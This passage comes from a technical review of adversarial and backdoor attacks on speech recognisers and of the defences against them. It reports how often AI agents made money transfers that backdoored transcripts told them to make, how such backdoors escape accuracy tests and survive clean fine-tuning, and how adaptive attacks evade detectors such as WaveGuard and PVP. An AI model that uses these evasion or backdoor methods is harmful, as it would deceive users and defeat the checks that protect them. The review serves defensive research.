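| Agent | Made the transfer, Whisper-medium transcripts | Made the transfer, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 94.8% |
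| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 48.9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus | 82.3% | 76.0% |

The paper's abstract says agents made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases, which doesn't match these averages. That figure is exactly 28 out of 32, so it may come from a single run. The percentages in the table count only transcripts that already contained the instruction. Combining the two steps for Whisper-medium and Opus gives a transfer for about 77% of Dench's clips.

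These rates are weak evidence of how well the agents resist manipulation. Zorz (2026) points out in *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* that the request seemed to come straight from the user. The agent has no audio to check the request against, and one successful transfer may be all the attacker wants.

### What an accuracy test would show

Someone who downloads a recogniser will probably check its WER on a public test set. Krčo and colleagues measured this WER before and after they planted the "I am hacked" backdoor for Dench. FLEURS is a multilingual collection of sentences read aloud. The two Qwen models are language models that take audio directly.

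| Model | LibriSpeech | FLEURS | VoxPopuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 3.46% → 4.15% | 6.69% → 13.24% | 12.48% → 16.21% |
| Parakeet | 2.4% → 3.05% | 9.2% → 10.29% | 13.1% → 14.67% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 3.54% → 3.88% | 5.87% → 30.92% | 13.84% → 14.61% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 5.75% → 1.87% | 9.90% → 26.32% | 12.88% → 10.44% |

On LibriSpeech, the backdoored Whisper-medium performs slightly worse than the original, and the larger Qwen model performs much better than before. LibriSpeech is a poor check because both training phases used LibriSpeech recordings. On FLEURS, which was not used in training, Whisper-medium's WER roughly doubled.

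That increase might make a tester suspicious, but it wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because fine-tuning on a narrow set of recordings can harm accuracy on other speech even without an attacker. Reading the transcripts wouldn't have helped either, since Whisper-medium never output "I am hacked" on any of the three test sets. The backdoor was easier to detect in the Qwen models, which output the phrase for 19% to 26% of the FLEURS recordings.

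Even a test set that included the target might not reveal the attack. If Dench had read one of the 2,620 clips in the LibriSpeech test set, replacing a transcript of average length would have raised WER by only about 0.04 percentage points.

### Removing a backdoor

Further training on clean recordings almost eliminated the backdoor in Whisper-medium. Krčo and colleagues tested this on models with backdoors targeting Patel and Watts, which had success rates of 55% and 66%. Training on VoxPopuli reduced the success rate to at most 2.3%, and training on clips of other celebrities reduced it to zero, even though the data didn't include the target's voice. The main danger is therefore to people who use a downloaded Whisper model without training it further.

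The backdoor was harder to remove from Qwen2.5-Omni 3B. Training on VoxPopuli reduced the attack's average success rate only from 46% to 32%. For Watts, the backdoor disappeared only when the clean data included her voice.

Clean fine-tuning did little against *GhostWord*, whose success rate on Whisper medium fell from 93.2% to 89.6%. One possible reason is that clean recordings never contain the trigger noise, so they give the model no examples that contradict the hidden rule, whereas all recorded speech contains the voice features that a speaker-activated backdoor relies on. Stronger methods, which try to make the model unlearn the rule or remove the parts of the model that encode it, cut *GhostWord*'s average success rate to 29.1% but raised clean WER from 21.5% to 45.0%.

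Yun and colleagues could largely remove their siren backdoor by training on at least 80 hours of transcribed speech, which brought WER in the presence of the siren below 20%. This took about 13 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and many people download a pretrained model because they don't have that much transcribed speech.

Disguising the speaker's voice before transcription also works against an attacker who doesn't expect it. Krčo and colleagues tested two methods, one that shifts the frequencies that characterise a voice and one that generates the same words in a new voice. On Whisper, the frequency shift reduced the attack's success rate to 7.3% for Patel and 3.4% for Watts. When the attacker included disguised recordings of the target in the second training phase, the rates rose to 74% and 99%. With the same change, the attacker achieved 64% and 53% against the newly generated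 voice.

It is unclear what the adapted models had learned to recognise. If the disguise really hides who is speaking, the models may be responding to the sound of the disguising software, in which case anyone using that software would trigger the same response. Krčo and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate for other people's disguised speech, which would settle the question.

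## What word error rate shows about an attack

Dar and colleagues observe that earlier work describes adversarial audio mainly by word and character error rates. There are practical reasons for this. An untargeted attack has no chosen text to compare the output with, and Abdullah and colleagues define it as successful whenever the output differs from the original. A success rate based on this definition counts one changed letter the same as an empty transcript, while WER distinguishes them. Researchers can also compare WER under attack directly with the clean WER on the same recordings. Scoring requires no listeners or language model judge, which helps when an experiment produces thousands of transcripts.

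### One attack, several scores

Suppose an attacker wants a voice assistant to write "unlock the front door" whatever anyone says, and tries this on four utterances.

| Spoken | Transcript under attack | Errors against the speech | Errors against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| lock the front door | unlock the front door | 1 | 0 |
| turn off the kitchen lights | (nothing) | 5 | 4 |
| call my sister after dinner | unlock the front door | 5 | 0 |
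| set an alarm for six thirty | set an alarm for six thirteen | 1 | 6 |

Without the attack, the recogniser gets the first three right but already makes one error in the last, where it writes "thirteen". One error in 20 words is a clean WER of 5%.

Let $y_j$ be the words spoken in utterance $j$, $t_j$ the attacker's target, $\hat y_j$ the transcript under attack, and $E(a,b)$ the fewest word edits that turn $b$ into $a$. The WER under attack is

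$$\mathrm{WER}_{\text{attack}} = \frac{\sum_j E(\hat y_j,\, y_j)}{\sum_j |y_j|} = \frac{12}{20} = 60\%$$

so the rise over clean WER is 55 percentage points. The WER against the target uses the attacker's text as the reference:

$$\mathrm{WER}_{\text{target}} = \frac{\sum_j E(\hat y_j,\, t_j)}{\sum_j |t_j|} = \frac{10}{16} = 62.5\%$$

When word error rate is measured against the attacker's target text, a low rate means the attack succeeded. The rate can exceed 100%. In the alarm example, six errors against a four-word target give a rate of 150%. Schönherr and colleagues explain that this happens when the recogniser transcribes the original words instead of the target or in addition to it.

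The exact-match success rate is the share of utterances whose transcript equals the target, which in this example is two of four, or 50%. The attack silences one of the four, or 25%. Raina and colleagues count an utterance as silenced when the recogniser's first token is the end token. They also report the average transcript length, which includes the effect of transcripts that the attack shortens but doesn't empty. Here it falls from 5 words to 3.5.

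The first utterance is the most worrying for the household, and it contributes one error out of twelve. The alarm utterance also contributes one, but the recogniser makes that error even without the attack. Counting every wrong transcript as a success would credit the attacker with that error, so an untargeted success rate should compare each transcript with the one the recogniser produces without the attack.

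Some attacks need their own measure of success. When Liu and colleagues add a phrase in front of the real transcript, they count the attack as successful if the transcript begins with that phrase. They then delete the phrase and compare the remainder with the recogniser's normal output. On the wav2vec 2.0 models, the remainder differed by 1% to 4%. On the turbo version of Whisper large-v3, the phrase appeared 98% of the time, but the rest of the transcript differed by 21%. The success rate alone doesn't show that a reader would be much more likely to notice something wrong in the Whisper transcripts.

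### Can people still understand the speech?

Researchers often use WER to compare recognisers as well as attacks. If two attacks are equally loud and one recogniser's WER is higher, they infer that it is the weaker one. This only works if people can still understand the altered speech, the attacks really are equally loud, the score has the same range for both recognisers, and the attacker searched equally well against both.

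In *Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks*, Tay, Ng and colleagues (2021) report an unusually direct test of whether people still understand the speech. They mixed each sentence with a reversed copy of itself at five volumes, gave the result to five recognisers, and had people type what they heard. The reversed copy has the same energy as the original, so turning the copy down by 15 dB gives an SNR of 15 dB. The table shows the average WER for three of the recognisers and for the listeners.

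| Added sound | DeepSpeech | Julius | wav2letter | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 76% | 16% | 7% |
| Reversed speech, 0 dB | 103% | 99% | 87% | 77% |
| Reversed speech, 5 dB | 82% | 93% | 65% | 36% |
| Reversed speech, 10 dB | 63% | 85% | 42% | 28% |
| Reversed speech, 15 dB | 35% | 78% | 26% | 10% |
| Reversed speech, 20 dB | 23% | 79% | 18% | 8% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 49% | 84% | 28% | 10% |

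The 15 dB row is better evidence of a fault in the recogniser than the second row. At 15 dB, DeepSpeech's WER rose from 13% to 35%, while the listeners' rose only from 7% to 10%. In the second row, DeepSpeech's WER was 103%, but the listeners' was 77%, so the reversed speech was mostly drowning out the sentence.

Julius's WER rose by just two points at 15 dB, the smallest rise of the three recognisers, because it was already getting three-quarters of the words wrong. The small rise makes Julius look robust, even though it got most words wrong under attack.

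Tay and colleagues measured a higher WER for Carlini and Wagner's attack than for their own 15 dB setting on all five recognisers, while listeners had a 10% WER for both. They nevertheless conclude that their setting beats Carlini and Wagner's attack because it produces a higher WER.

The listener figures are also weaker than they look. Seven people each transcribed 34 clips of a single type, and there were seven types, so each figure in the last column probably comes from one person. A three-point difference between two people could easily be due to hearing or care. The listening test by Schönherr and colleagues is much firmer evidence that an attack left speech intelligible, because the same people transcribed both kinds of clip equally well. The widest gap between human and machine errors comes from Liao and colleagues, whose ten listeners got 5.47% of the words wrong in vocoder-made clips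 on which Whisper small had a WER of 75%.

Whether a clip sounds altered is a separate question from whether people can understand it. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 participants rated 82% of the original clips as clean, but only 36% of those with a masked perturbation. They could still transcribe the speech correctly.

### Equal by which measure?

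How two attacks compare in loudness can depend on the measure. Schönherr and colleagues first let the perturbation exceed the hearing thresholds by up to 20 dB and then allowed no excess. The average excess fell from 5.5 to 3.1 dB, so the stricter setting was quieter by that measure. But the SNR also fell, from 21.8 to 19.4 dB, which means the perturbation was louder relative to the original audio. The reversal may be partly due to the choice of clips, because the SNR figures cover only successful examples.

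SNR makes even less sense for a sound played before the speech. If it is calculated over the whole recording, the same sound has an SNR about 12 dB higher before 30 seconds of speech than before two, because the longer speech has 15 times as much energy. Liu and colleagues avoid this by measuring how far each of their sounds departs from the notification tone or car horn it imitates, so their "SNR" of 25 dB doesn't depend on the speech. A higher value also didn't mean that listeners found the sounds more natural. They rated the sounds made for Whisper turbo, at 25.1 dB, 2.4 out of 5 for naturalness and those for Whisper base, at 12.6 dB, 2.9, although the ratings varied widely.

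Liao and colleagues consider exact matching meaningless across added noise, opening sounds and vocoder attacks, so they set a minimum for sound quality instead. They score each version of an attack with three programs that predict listeners' ratings, and discard any version that scores below 2.5 on any of the three. They then choose the remaining version with the highest error rate on the surrogate model. This is a sensible compromise, but the programs estimate how good a recording sounds, and a clip can sound clean even though a word in it has become hard to make out.

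Accounting for an attack's loudness can reverse the conclusion suggested by its WER. Shah and Raj (2024), in *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR*, ran Qin and colleagues' masked attack on recognisers that differed only in the features they extract from sound. Against the usual mel features, the attack reached a WER of 6.6% against the target at an SNR of 21.3 dB. Against features that imitate the way the ear suppresses neighbouring frequencies, it reached 0% but was much louder, at an SNR of 8.6 dB.

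The second recogniser output every word the attacker wanted, so it is the weaker of the two by error rate alone. But the perturbation used against it had about 14% of the energy of the speech, compared with less than 1% for the first, and Shah and Raj expect people to hear it clearly. They therefore call an attack successful only if the WER against the target is low and the SNR is high. They tested only ten recordings, so the exact figures matter less than the principle of reading WER and SNR together.

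### Different ceilings

An attack that empties every transcript has a WER of exactly 100%. Liao and colleagues measured 99.5% for the muting sound on Whisper small, compared with 75% for their own attack. But a blank transcript is easy to notice, so the higher WER doesn't make muting the more harmful attack.

WER can exceed 100% because there is no limit to how many extra words a model can insert by repeating itself or inventing text. In Liu and colleagues' untargeted attack, all six Whisper models had a WER between 99.7% and 103.4%, while two Omnilingual models from Meta, which use a language model as the decoder, had 151% and 181%. Substitutions and deletions together can't exceed 100%, so the 181% must include at least 81 inserted words for every 100 in the reference. These extra words don't necessarily make the transcripts less usable than Whisper's. A WER near 100% is also ambiguous,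 because an empty transcript and one with every word replaced both have a WER of 100%.

Capping the rate at 100%, as some researchers do, makes averages easier to compare but hides insertions. Reporting substitutions, deletions and insertions separately would keep that information. An attack that silences the recogniser causes mostly deletions, while one that makes it repeat itself causes mostly insertions.

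An attack that can reach only a fraction $p$ of the words in an utterance, and doesn't cause insertions, can raise WER by at most $p$. This limits the WER increase from the Semantic Gambit, which covers three seconds of speech, and even more so from attacks on single words. *GhostWord* raised the WER of two recognisers by only 8 to 13 points, although its triggers worked 76% to 93% of the time. The backdoor that adds or removes "not" would raise WER by about ten points in a ten-word sentence. Ranking attacks by WER would put both near the bottom.

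### The Speech Robust Bench

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark designed to test recognisers against ordinary noise and deliberate attacks in the same way. It contains 114 kinds of difficult audio, including accents, dinner-party conversations, echo, sound effects and two kinds of attack. The basic score is the rise in WER over clean speech.

For everything except attacks, they adjust the average for difficulty by dividing the rise in word error rate by an estimate of how much worse the recording sounds. The estimate comes from two programs that predict listeners' ratings. The faintest white noise has a difficulty score of 52 and the loudest 101, so a ten-point rise counts nearly twice as much under the faintest noise. The reasoning is that a recogniser should make fewer errors on audio that sounds almost clean.

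Shah and colleagues don't make this adjustment for attacks. Every recogniser receives the same noisy files and so has the same divisor, but PGD computes a different perturbation for each one. The divisors would then differ, and a recogniser could move up the ranking only because its perturbation sounded worse. Leaving the rise unadjusted seems the better choice, since the benchmark gives the attacker the same loudness limit for every recogniser. One could still argue that a recogniser deserves credit for forcing the attacker to make an uglier sound, which is how Shah and Raj read their 8.6 dB result.

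The limits are 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB. At 40 dB the perturbation has one ten-thousandth of the energy of the speech, and at 10 dB it has a tenth. The published score averages over all four limits, so a recogniser that fails only under loud noise can have the same score as one that fails even under noise nobody would hear.

The table compares four of the English recognisers. The last two columns give the rise in word error rate, in percentage points, for PGD on each recording and for a universal perturbation.

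| Recogniser | Clean WER | Adjusted rise, no attack | Rise, PGD | Rise, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0% | 13.0 | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Whisper base | 9.6% | 33.6 | 88.5 | 2.7 |
| Parakeet CTC, 1.1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 15.9 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 42.4 | 31.1 | 16.6 |

Of these four models, wav2vec 2.0 performed worst under ordinary difficulties and the universal perturbation, but best under PGD. Whisper base performed worst under PGD and best under the universal perturbation. Calling either model "robust to attack" therefore makes little sense without naming the attack.

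Shah and colleagues conclude that the wav2vec family is the most robust to adversarial attacks. That assumes PGD searched equally well against every recogniser, which is doubtful. Word error rate under attack measures the damage from the most harmful perturbation the attacker found, and a better search could find a more harmful one. In Chiquier and colleagues' tests, PGD did far more damage to a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser.

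The CTC loss may help explain the low figure, since Carlini and Wagner found it inefficient for targeted attacks. But Parakeet is also a CTC recogniser, and its WER rose by 71 points, so the loss can't be the whole explanation. Shah and Raj suspect a related problem, that abrupt cut-offs in one of their own features may have given the attack misleading gradients.

The rise in WER under attack can favour a recogniser that was already inaccurate. In the Spanish results, PGD raised the WER of Meta's multilingual recogniser MMS from 15.7% to 69.5%, and that of Whisper large-v2 from 5.8% to 70.8%. The rise was smaller for MMS (53.8 points against 65.0), but anyone relying on the transcripts would have been about equally badly off with either. Whisper base's WER rose by 159.5 points, which mostly reflects inserted text.

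### Who wants a garbled transcript?

Carlini and Wagner object that random misspellings are of no use to an attacker. By this reasoning, an attack may produce a high word error rate (WER) without achieving anything an attacker would want. Writing "test sentense" for "test sentence" gives a WER of 50%, though no reader would be misled. The character error rate is under 8%, since only one of 13 characters is wrong.

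The usual reply is that some people want to prevent transcription and don't care what the recogniser writes. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019), which introduced the Kenansville attack, describes a dissident whose government transcribes telephone calls in bulk. The title comes from a recogniser that turned "no evil" into "Kenansville", a town in Florida, though any unrelated word would have served the dissident as well. *TransferBreaker* gives further cases, including evading content moderation, keyword searches and audit logs. Liu and colleagues call this aim transcript denial and add that a corrupted record of a meeting loses its value as evidence.

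I find no single WER at which denial begins, and the figure is most useful near the extremes.

Very little of a conversation is transcribed correctly at a word error rate of 95%, but most of it is at 30%, and a keyword search may still find the name a dissident hoped to hide. The share of keywords that the recogniser missed would measure more directly whether the attack had worked.

*TransferBreaker* also gives a reason to study untargeted attacks even if targeted ones are the main concern. If a recogniser kept the correct transcript under every perturbation within some limit, no attacker could make it write anything else within that limit. Similarly, if no perturbation within the limit could cause more than three word errors, an attacker could not produce any target transcript that differs from the speech by more than three words. That would rule out replacing a long sentence with an unrelated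 command, but not changing "lock the front door" to "unlock the front door", which takes only one word error. An experiment cannot prove that word errors stay below such a maximum, because it counts only the errors that one search found.

### Figures that make two results comparable

*Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025), a study of attacks on software that cleans up noisy speech, uses separate sets of scores for how closely the output matches the attacker's speech and how much the attack changed the input. In the first set, it averages the WER over five versions of Whisper so that the result depends less on the quirks of one recogniser.

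The same separation works for attacks on recognisers. To compare two results, a reader needs at least these figures from each, for the same recordings and with the same text normalisation:

- the clean WER and the WER under attack, pooled over all words and uncapped, with substitutions, deletions and insertions listed separately
- the share of empty transcripts and, for a targeted attack, the exact-match success rate and the WER against the target
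- the SNR relative to the speech, at more than one level, and the part of the utterance that the perturbation covers
- the recogniser's WER with ordinary noise at the same SNR
- the WER of the same group of listeners on the original and the altered recordings
- the attacker's access to the recogniser, and the number of search steps or queries

Matching the SNR of two attacks does not make them comparable if one adds a hiss and the other plays a burst before the first word. The best common basis for comparison is then the listeners' error rates, together with their judgements of how suspicious each recording sounds.

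## Defences and how to tell whether they work

Some defences against altered audio are designed to recover the right transcript, so that the recogniser still writes "lock the front door" despite the perturbation. Others are designed only to detect that someone has altered the recording. Detection is easier, and it may be enough for a door lock, because the device can ignore the command. It is less useful to a doctor dictating a note, who still has no note. It doesn't help at all against an attacker who only wants to prevent transcription, because a rejected recording isn't transcribed.

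The evidence for a defence usually comes from experiments, which measure robustness only to the attacks that researchers tried. A few defences also have a mathematical proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the output by more than a stated amount. The proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they use the type of perturbation it describes and stay below that size.

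### Attacks designed for the defence

Many quiet perturbations are fragile. Carlini and Wagner's stopped working when a little random noise was added, so almost any processing of the sound will break them. If old adversarial examples are transcribed correctly after passing through a filter, that shows the examples were fragile, but not what an attacker who knew about the filter could do.

A fair test therefore uses an adaptive attack, which includes the defence in the search. If $g$ is the processing that the defence applies before recognition and $t$ is the attacker's target, the attacker solves

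$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(x+\delta),\,t\big)$$

instead of minimising $L(x+\delta,\,t)$.

Some defences make the attacker's gradient search difficult without making the recogniser any safer. For example, rounding each sample to a coarser scale makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, because the output stays constant while the input changes slightly, then jumps. An attacker can get around this with a straight-through estimator, which runs the real rounding forwards but treats it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient backwards. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, just as an over-the-air attack averages over rooms.

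In *WaveGuard*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) describe a detector that had not been thoroughly tested against attacks designed to evade it. It transcribed the first part of a recording separately and checked whether the result matched the start of the full transcript. Other researchers then designed an attack for this detector, and it missed every adversarial example.

### Filters, compression and WaveGuard

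The simplest defences, such as low-pass filters and MP3 compression, remove parts of the sound that aren't needed to understand speech. Wong and Shen suggest that a low-pass filter might work against the sound that mutes Whisper.

Adaptive attacks defeat simple filters. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, tested five such filters, including low-pass filtering, smoothing and a lower sampling rate, on a recogniser for the spoken digits zero to nine. After 100 steps of adaptive PGD, the recogniser got at most 1% of the recordings right with any of the filters, the same as with no defence.

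MP3 compression worked slightly better against a targeted attack on full sentences. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) found that Carlini and Wagner's attack still succeeded, but at an SNR of 16 dB instead of 27 dB, so the perturbation needed about 12 times as much energy.

To detect adversarial audio, WaveGuard transcribes a recording twice, once as received and once after a transformation, and flags it if the two transcripts differ by more than a set character error rate. The transformation should disrupt a fragile adversarial perturbation, changing the transcript, but have little effect on how ordinary speech is transcribed.

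Hussain and colleagues tried five transformations. The three simple ones are filtering, rounding the samples, and lowering the sampling rate and raising it again. The other two rebuild the sound from a compact description of speech. One reduces the recording to a mel spectrogram and reconstructs a waveform from it. The second, linear predictive coding, models the speaker's vocal tract as a filter and resynthesises the speech from the filter's settings.

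All five detectors worked well against attacks that were not designed to evade them. They distinguished attacked recordings from clean ones with 95% to 100% accuracy for three targeted attacks and 83% to 92% for a universal perturbation.

The transformations recovered the speaker's words in some cases but not others. DeepSpeech transcribed one attacked recording as "browse to evil dot com", but after the mel reconstruction it transcribed the real sentence with one letter missing. Another attack, built to survive room echo, turned a sentence about sand pits into a request to cancel a medical appointment. After the same reconstruction, the transcript was "lady galogolfe and lygam amethurical appointment". WaveGuard can easily flag that recording, but the reconstruction didn't recover the original sentence.

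To evade WaveGuard, an attacker needs both transcripts to show the target. Hussain and colleagues therefore minimised

$$c\,\|\delta\|_2^2 + L(x+\delta,\,t) + L\big(g(x+\delta),\,t\big)$$

under a limit on the peak of the perturbation, which they raised until the detector failed. Half of the test recordings were clean, so an accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Transformation | Perturbation peak relative to speech | Detection accuracy |
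|---|---|---|
| No defence | −45 dB | – |
| Filtering | −44 dB | 50% |
| Rounding | −37 dB | 50% |
| Lower sampling rate | −33 dB | 50% |
| Linear predictive coding | −29 dB | 86% |
| Mel reconstruction | −29 dB | 95.5% |
| Linear predictive coding, louder attack | −17 dB | 50% |
| Mel reconstruction, louder attack | −15 dB | 50% |

Filtering barely hindered the attacker. WaveGuard's two speech-based transformations failed only when the perturbation was more than 25 times the size needed without a defence, which is loud enough for people to notice. These are WaveGuard's best results, but they cover only targeted attacks on one older recogniser.

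False alarms are a practical problem for any detector, because nearly all the speech it checks is genuine. WaveGuard could catch most of the non-adaptive targeted attacks without flagging any of the 100 clean recordings, but a sample that small is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, someone who gives a device 20 commands a day would have a genuine command rejected about every other day.

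### Neural audio codecs

Neural audio codecs compress sound much further than MP3 does at similar quality. An encoder network turns the audio into a series of vectors. The codec replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook, then uses a second codebook for the remaining error, and so on. A decoder network turns the chosen entries back into sound. Using fewer codebooks discards more fine detail, which may include the adversarial perturbation, but it also preserves less of the speech.

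Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, placed three neural audio codecs in front of the base version of Whisper. Without a defence, PGD computed without knowledge of the codec raised Whisper's WER from 5.3% to 38.5%. Under the same attack, WER was 9% to 11% with a neural codec in place and about 19% with MP3 or Opus, which are conventional formats.

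The codecs then seemed to do even better against a standard adaptive attack, which used the straight-through estimator and averaged over small random changes. WER was only about 7% with a perturbation limit five times as high as before.

If an adaptive attack does less damage than one made without knowledge of the defence, there is reason to suspect the attack. An attacker who knows about the defence and may use a louder perturbation can always fall back on what worked without that knowledge. Prescott and colleagues measured how much each search had changed the loss it was optimising and found that the standard attack had made little progress. That attack treats choosing the nearest codebook entry as if it did nothing, which gives a poor gradient because the step changes the input drastically.

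The replacement uses a weighted average of the codebook entries during the search, with the largest weights on the nearest entries, and gradually concentrates the weight until the average approaches the codec's real choice. The final test uses the real codec. This attack raised WER substantially at the settings that had looked safest and largely removed the advantage of an intermediate number of codebooks. It used one fixed schedule for all codecs, so a tuned version might raise WER further. An "adaptive" test is therefore good evidence only if the attack's search made progress.

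### Purification with a generative model

Wu and colleagues propose AudioPure, a defence that is meant to remove the perturbation by regenerating the speech. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic audio in small steps. AudioPure first adds enough random noise to the recording to swamp the perturbation, then runs the model for a few steps to remove the noise. The result should sound like the original speech without the perturbation.

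Wu and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the statistical distributions of clean and attacked audio closer together, but the noise also destroys speech, so the amount used is a compromise. Against a quiet ten-step attack, accuracy on spoken digits was 94% with one step of noise and 67% with ten steps. Against a perturbation eight times as large, accuracy was 0% with one step of noise and 69% with five.

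AudioPure, which uses a diffusion process to purify the waveform, was tested with an adaptive attack that computed gradients through the whole process and averaged over its randomness. With the default three diffusion steps, accuracy was 97% on clean recordings and 84% after 100 steps of PGD. A version that purified the spectrogram instead fell to 49% under one of the attacks.

The evidence is less encouraging for full transcription, which is far harder than choosing among ten digits. *TransferBreaker* tested diffusion purification with a fine-tuned Whisper medium model on Portuguese. With purification, WER was 29.4% on clean audio and 54.4% under attacks transferred from another model. The paper's own variant of adversarial fine-tuning had a WER of 15.1% on clean audio and 21.7% under attack. An ordinary speech denoiser preserved clean accuracy but did not provide useful protection, with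 a WER of 62.5% under attack.

### Changing the numerical precision

*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) changes the precision of the recogniser's arithmetic. Modern hardware can store numbers in 32 bits or in either of two 16-bit formats, which round more coarsely. Ordinary speech gives nearly the same transcript in all three formats, but a perturbation tuned to one often fails in another.

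PVP is a defence that picks a format at random for each recording. Pizarro and colleagues attacked 12 English recognisers with Carlini and Wagner's method. When the format matched the attacker's, almost every attack produced its exact target. With a random format, an average of 34% to 73% of attacks still did so, depending on the recogniser. That is a weak defence for a device that acts on commands, since an attacker can try again. Pizarro and colleagues compared the transcripts only with the attacker's target, so the results don't show how often PVP recovered the speaker's own words.

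PVP can also detect attacks by comparing the transcripts from the three formats. Pizarro and colleagues report the probability that it rates an attacked recording as more suspicious than a clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. PVP scored 0.91 to 0.98 on two of the recogniser designs they tested, but 0.75 to 0.86 on Whisper and another transformer. DistriBlock, an earlier detector that measures uncertainty in the recogniser's output for each token, scored at least 0.94 on all of them, but it needs access to the recogniser's probabilities.

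The adaptive attack minimised the loss in all three formats at once, and it succeeded every time. On German recordings, it needed only slightly more noise than the ordinary attack, with the SNR, averaged over short frames, 1 to 2.4 dB lower.

A combination of PVP and DistriBlock was harder to evade. In its most demanding form, it forced the SNR down to between −0.5 and 3.6 dB, where the perturbation is nearly as strong as the speech or stronger. The adaptive attacks ran for 1,000 steps, compared with 4,000 for the ordinary ones, so a longer search might find a quieter perturbation.

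### Training on attacked speech

Adversarial training changes the recogniser instead of the sound. During training, the developer attacks each recording and teaches the model to transcribe the attacked version correctly:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The inner maximisation is the expensive part. With a ten-step attack, each training step needs roughly eleven passes through the network instead of one. Olivier and Raj point out that this is harder for speech than for images because strong attacks on speech take much longer to compute.

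In Wu and colleagues' digit test, adversarial training kept accuracy at 71% under the kind of attack used in training, which limited the perturbation's peak, and at 65% under one that limited its total energy. Under an attack that only queries the recogniser, accuracy was 92% with adversarial training and 86% with AudioPure.

The larger worry is an attack of a different kind from the one a defence was trained against. *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* (2026) provides evidence from a related task, telling real voices from synthetic ones. The attacker changes the balance of frequencies with a filter instead of adding noise. Training against added noise helped on recordings similar to the training data but didn't protect the detector on recordings collected from real-world sources. Training against filters helped partly, but it also led to more errors on unaltered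 recordings.

### Smoothing and what its guarantee covers

Randomised smoothing transcribes many copies of a recording, each with different random noise added, and takes a vote on the transcripts. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's perturbation, the noisy copies of a clean recording and of an attacked one are statistically almost the same, so the attack should rarely change the vote.

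Voting is simple when the output is one of ten digits, but voting on whole transcripts fails for sentences. Olivier and Raj typically got 100 different transcripts from 100 noisy copies of a recording, so they voted word by word with ROVER, which aligns the transcripts and picks the most common word at each position. They also fine-tuned the recogniser on noisy speech so that the added noise would cause fewer errors.

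The tests of the smoothing defence used adaptive attacks, with a straight-through estimator for parts that had no gradient and 16 gradients averaged per step to deal with the randomness. Attacks could still succeed against the smoothed models, but they were easy to hear. PGD made the undefended DeepSpeech 2 get every word wrong at an SNR of 25 dB but needed 10 to 15 dB against the defended versions. Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack needed 14 dB or 8 dB, depending on the amount of smoothing noise, compared with 27 dB without a defence.

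Olivier and Raj also prove a guarantee. Let $f(x)$ be the transcript of one noisy copy of recording $x$, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, and $s$ any sentence. If

$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{WER}(f(x),\,s) < k\big] \ge p > \tfrac12$$

then for every perturbation with $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$,

$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{WER}(f(x+\delta),\,s) < k\big] > \tfrac12$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In words, if most noisy copies of the clean recording give a transcript close to $s$, then more than half of the noisy copies of the attacked recording do too.

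The guarantee counts a transcript as "close" if its WER is below $k$, so with $k$ at 30% it allows "unlock the front door" in place of "lock the front door", a WER of 25%. The guarantee also applies only to single noisy transcripts, not to the result of the word-by-word vote.

The guarantee also covers only extremely quiet perturbations. Suppose 90% of the noisy copies of a two-second recording give a close transcript. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$, and the guarantee covers perturbations of size up to $1.28\,\sigma$. The smoothing noise has a size of about $\sigma\sqrt{32{,}000} \approx 179\,\sigma$, which is 43 dB louder. Olivier and Raj's weaker noise had an SNR of about 10 to 14 dB, so the guarantee would apply only at an SNR above roughly 53 to 57 dB. At 53 dB, the perturbation has 1/200,000 of the speech's energy. The measured robustness of their system extends to perturbations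 some 40 dB louder than this calculation would let them guarantee.

Even checking the condition means transcribing each recording thousands of times, which Olivier and Raj consider impractical for large recognisers. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls computing time the main weakness of smoothing in general.

Wu and colleagues calculated guarantees for spoken digits, using 100,000 noisy samples. They proved that 40% of recordings would still be recognised correctly under any perturbation up to a size of 0.25. When they attacked AudioPure at almost exactly that size, 84% were still recognised correctly. The two figures come from different noise settings, but they show that proven and measured robustness can differ widely even on an easy task.

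A guarantee also depends on where the defence adds the noise. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) explains that noise added to the waveform protects against small changes to the waveform, while noise added to features protects against small changes to those features, so the same certified size means different things in the two cases. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness doesn't yet amount to security, says smoothing guarantees apply to additive perturbations. An attacker who regenerates the recording can change the samples so much that the guarantee no longer applies.

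### What the defences cost

The figures below are for speech that nobody has attacked. Those for Whisper small come from Liao and colleagues.

| Defence | Recogniser | Clean WER, without → with | Extra computing in use |
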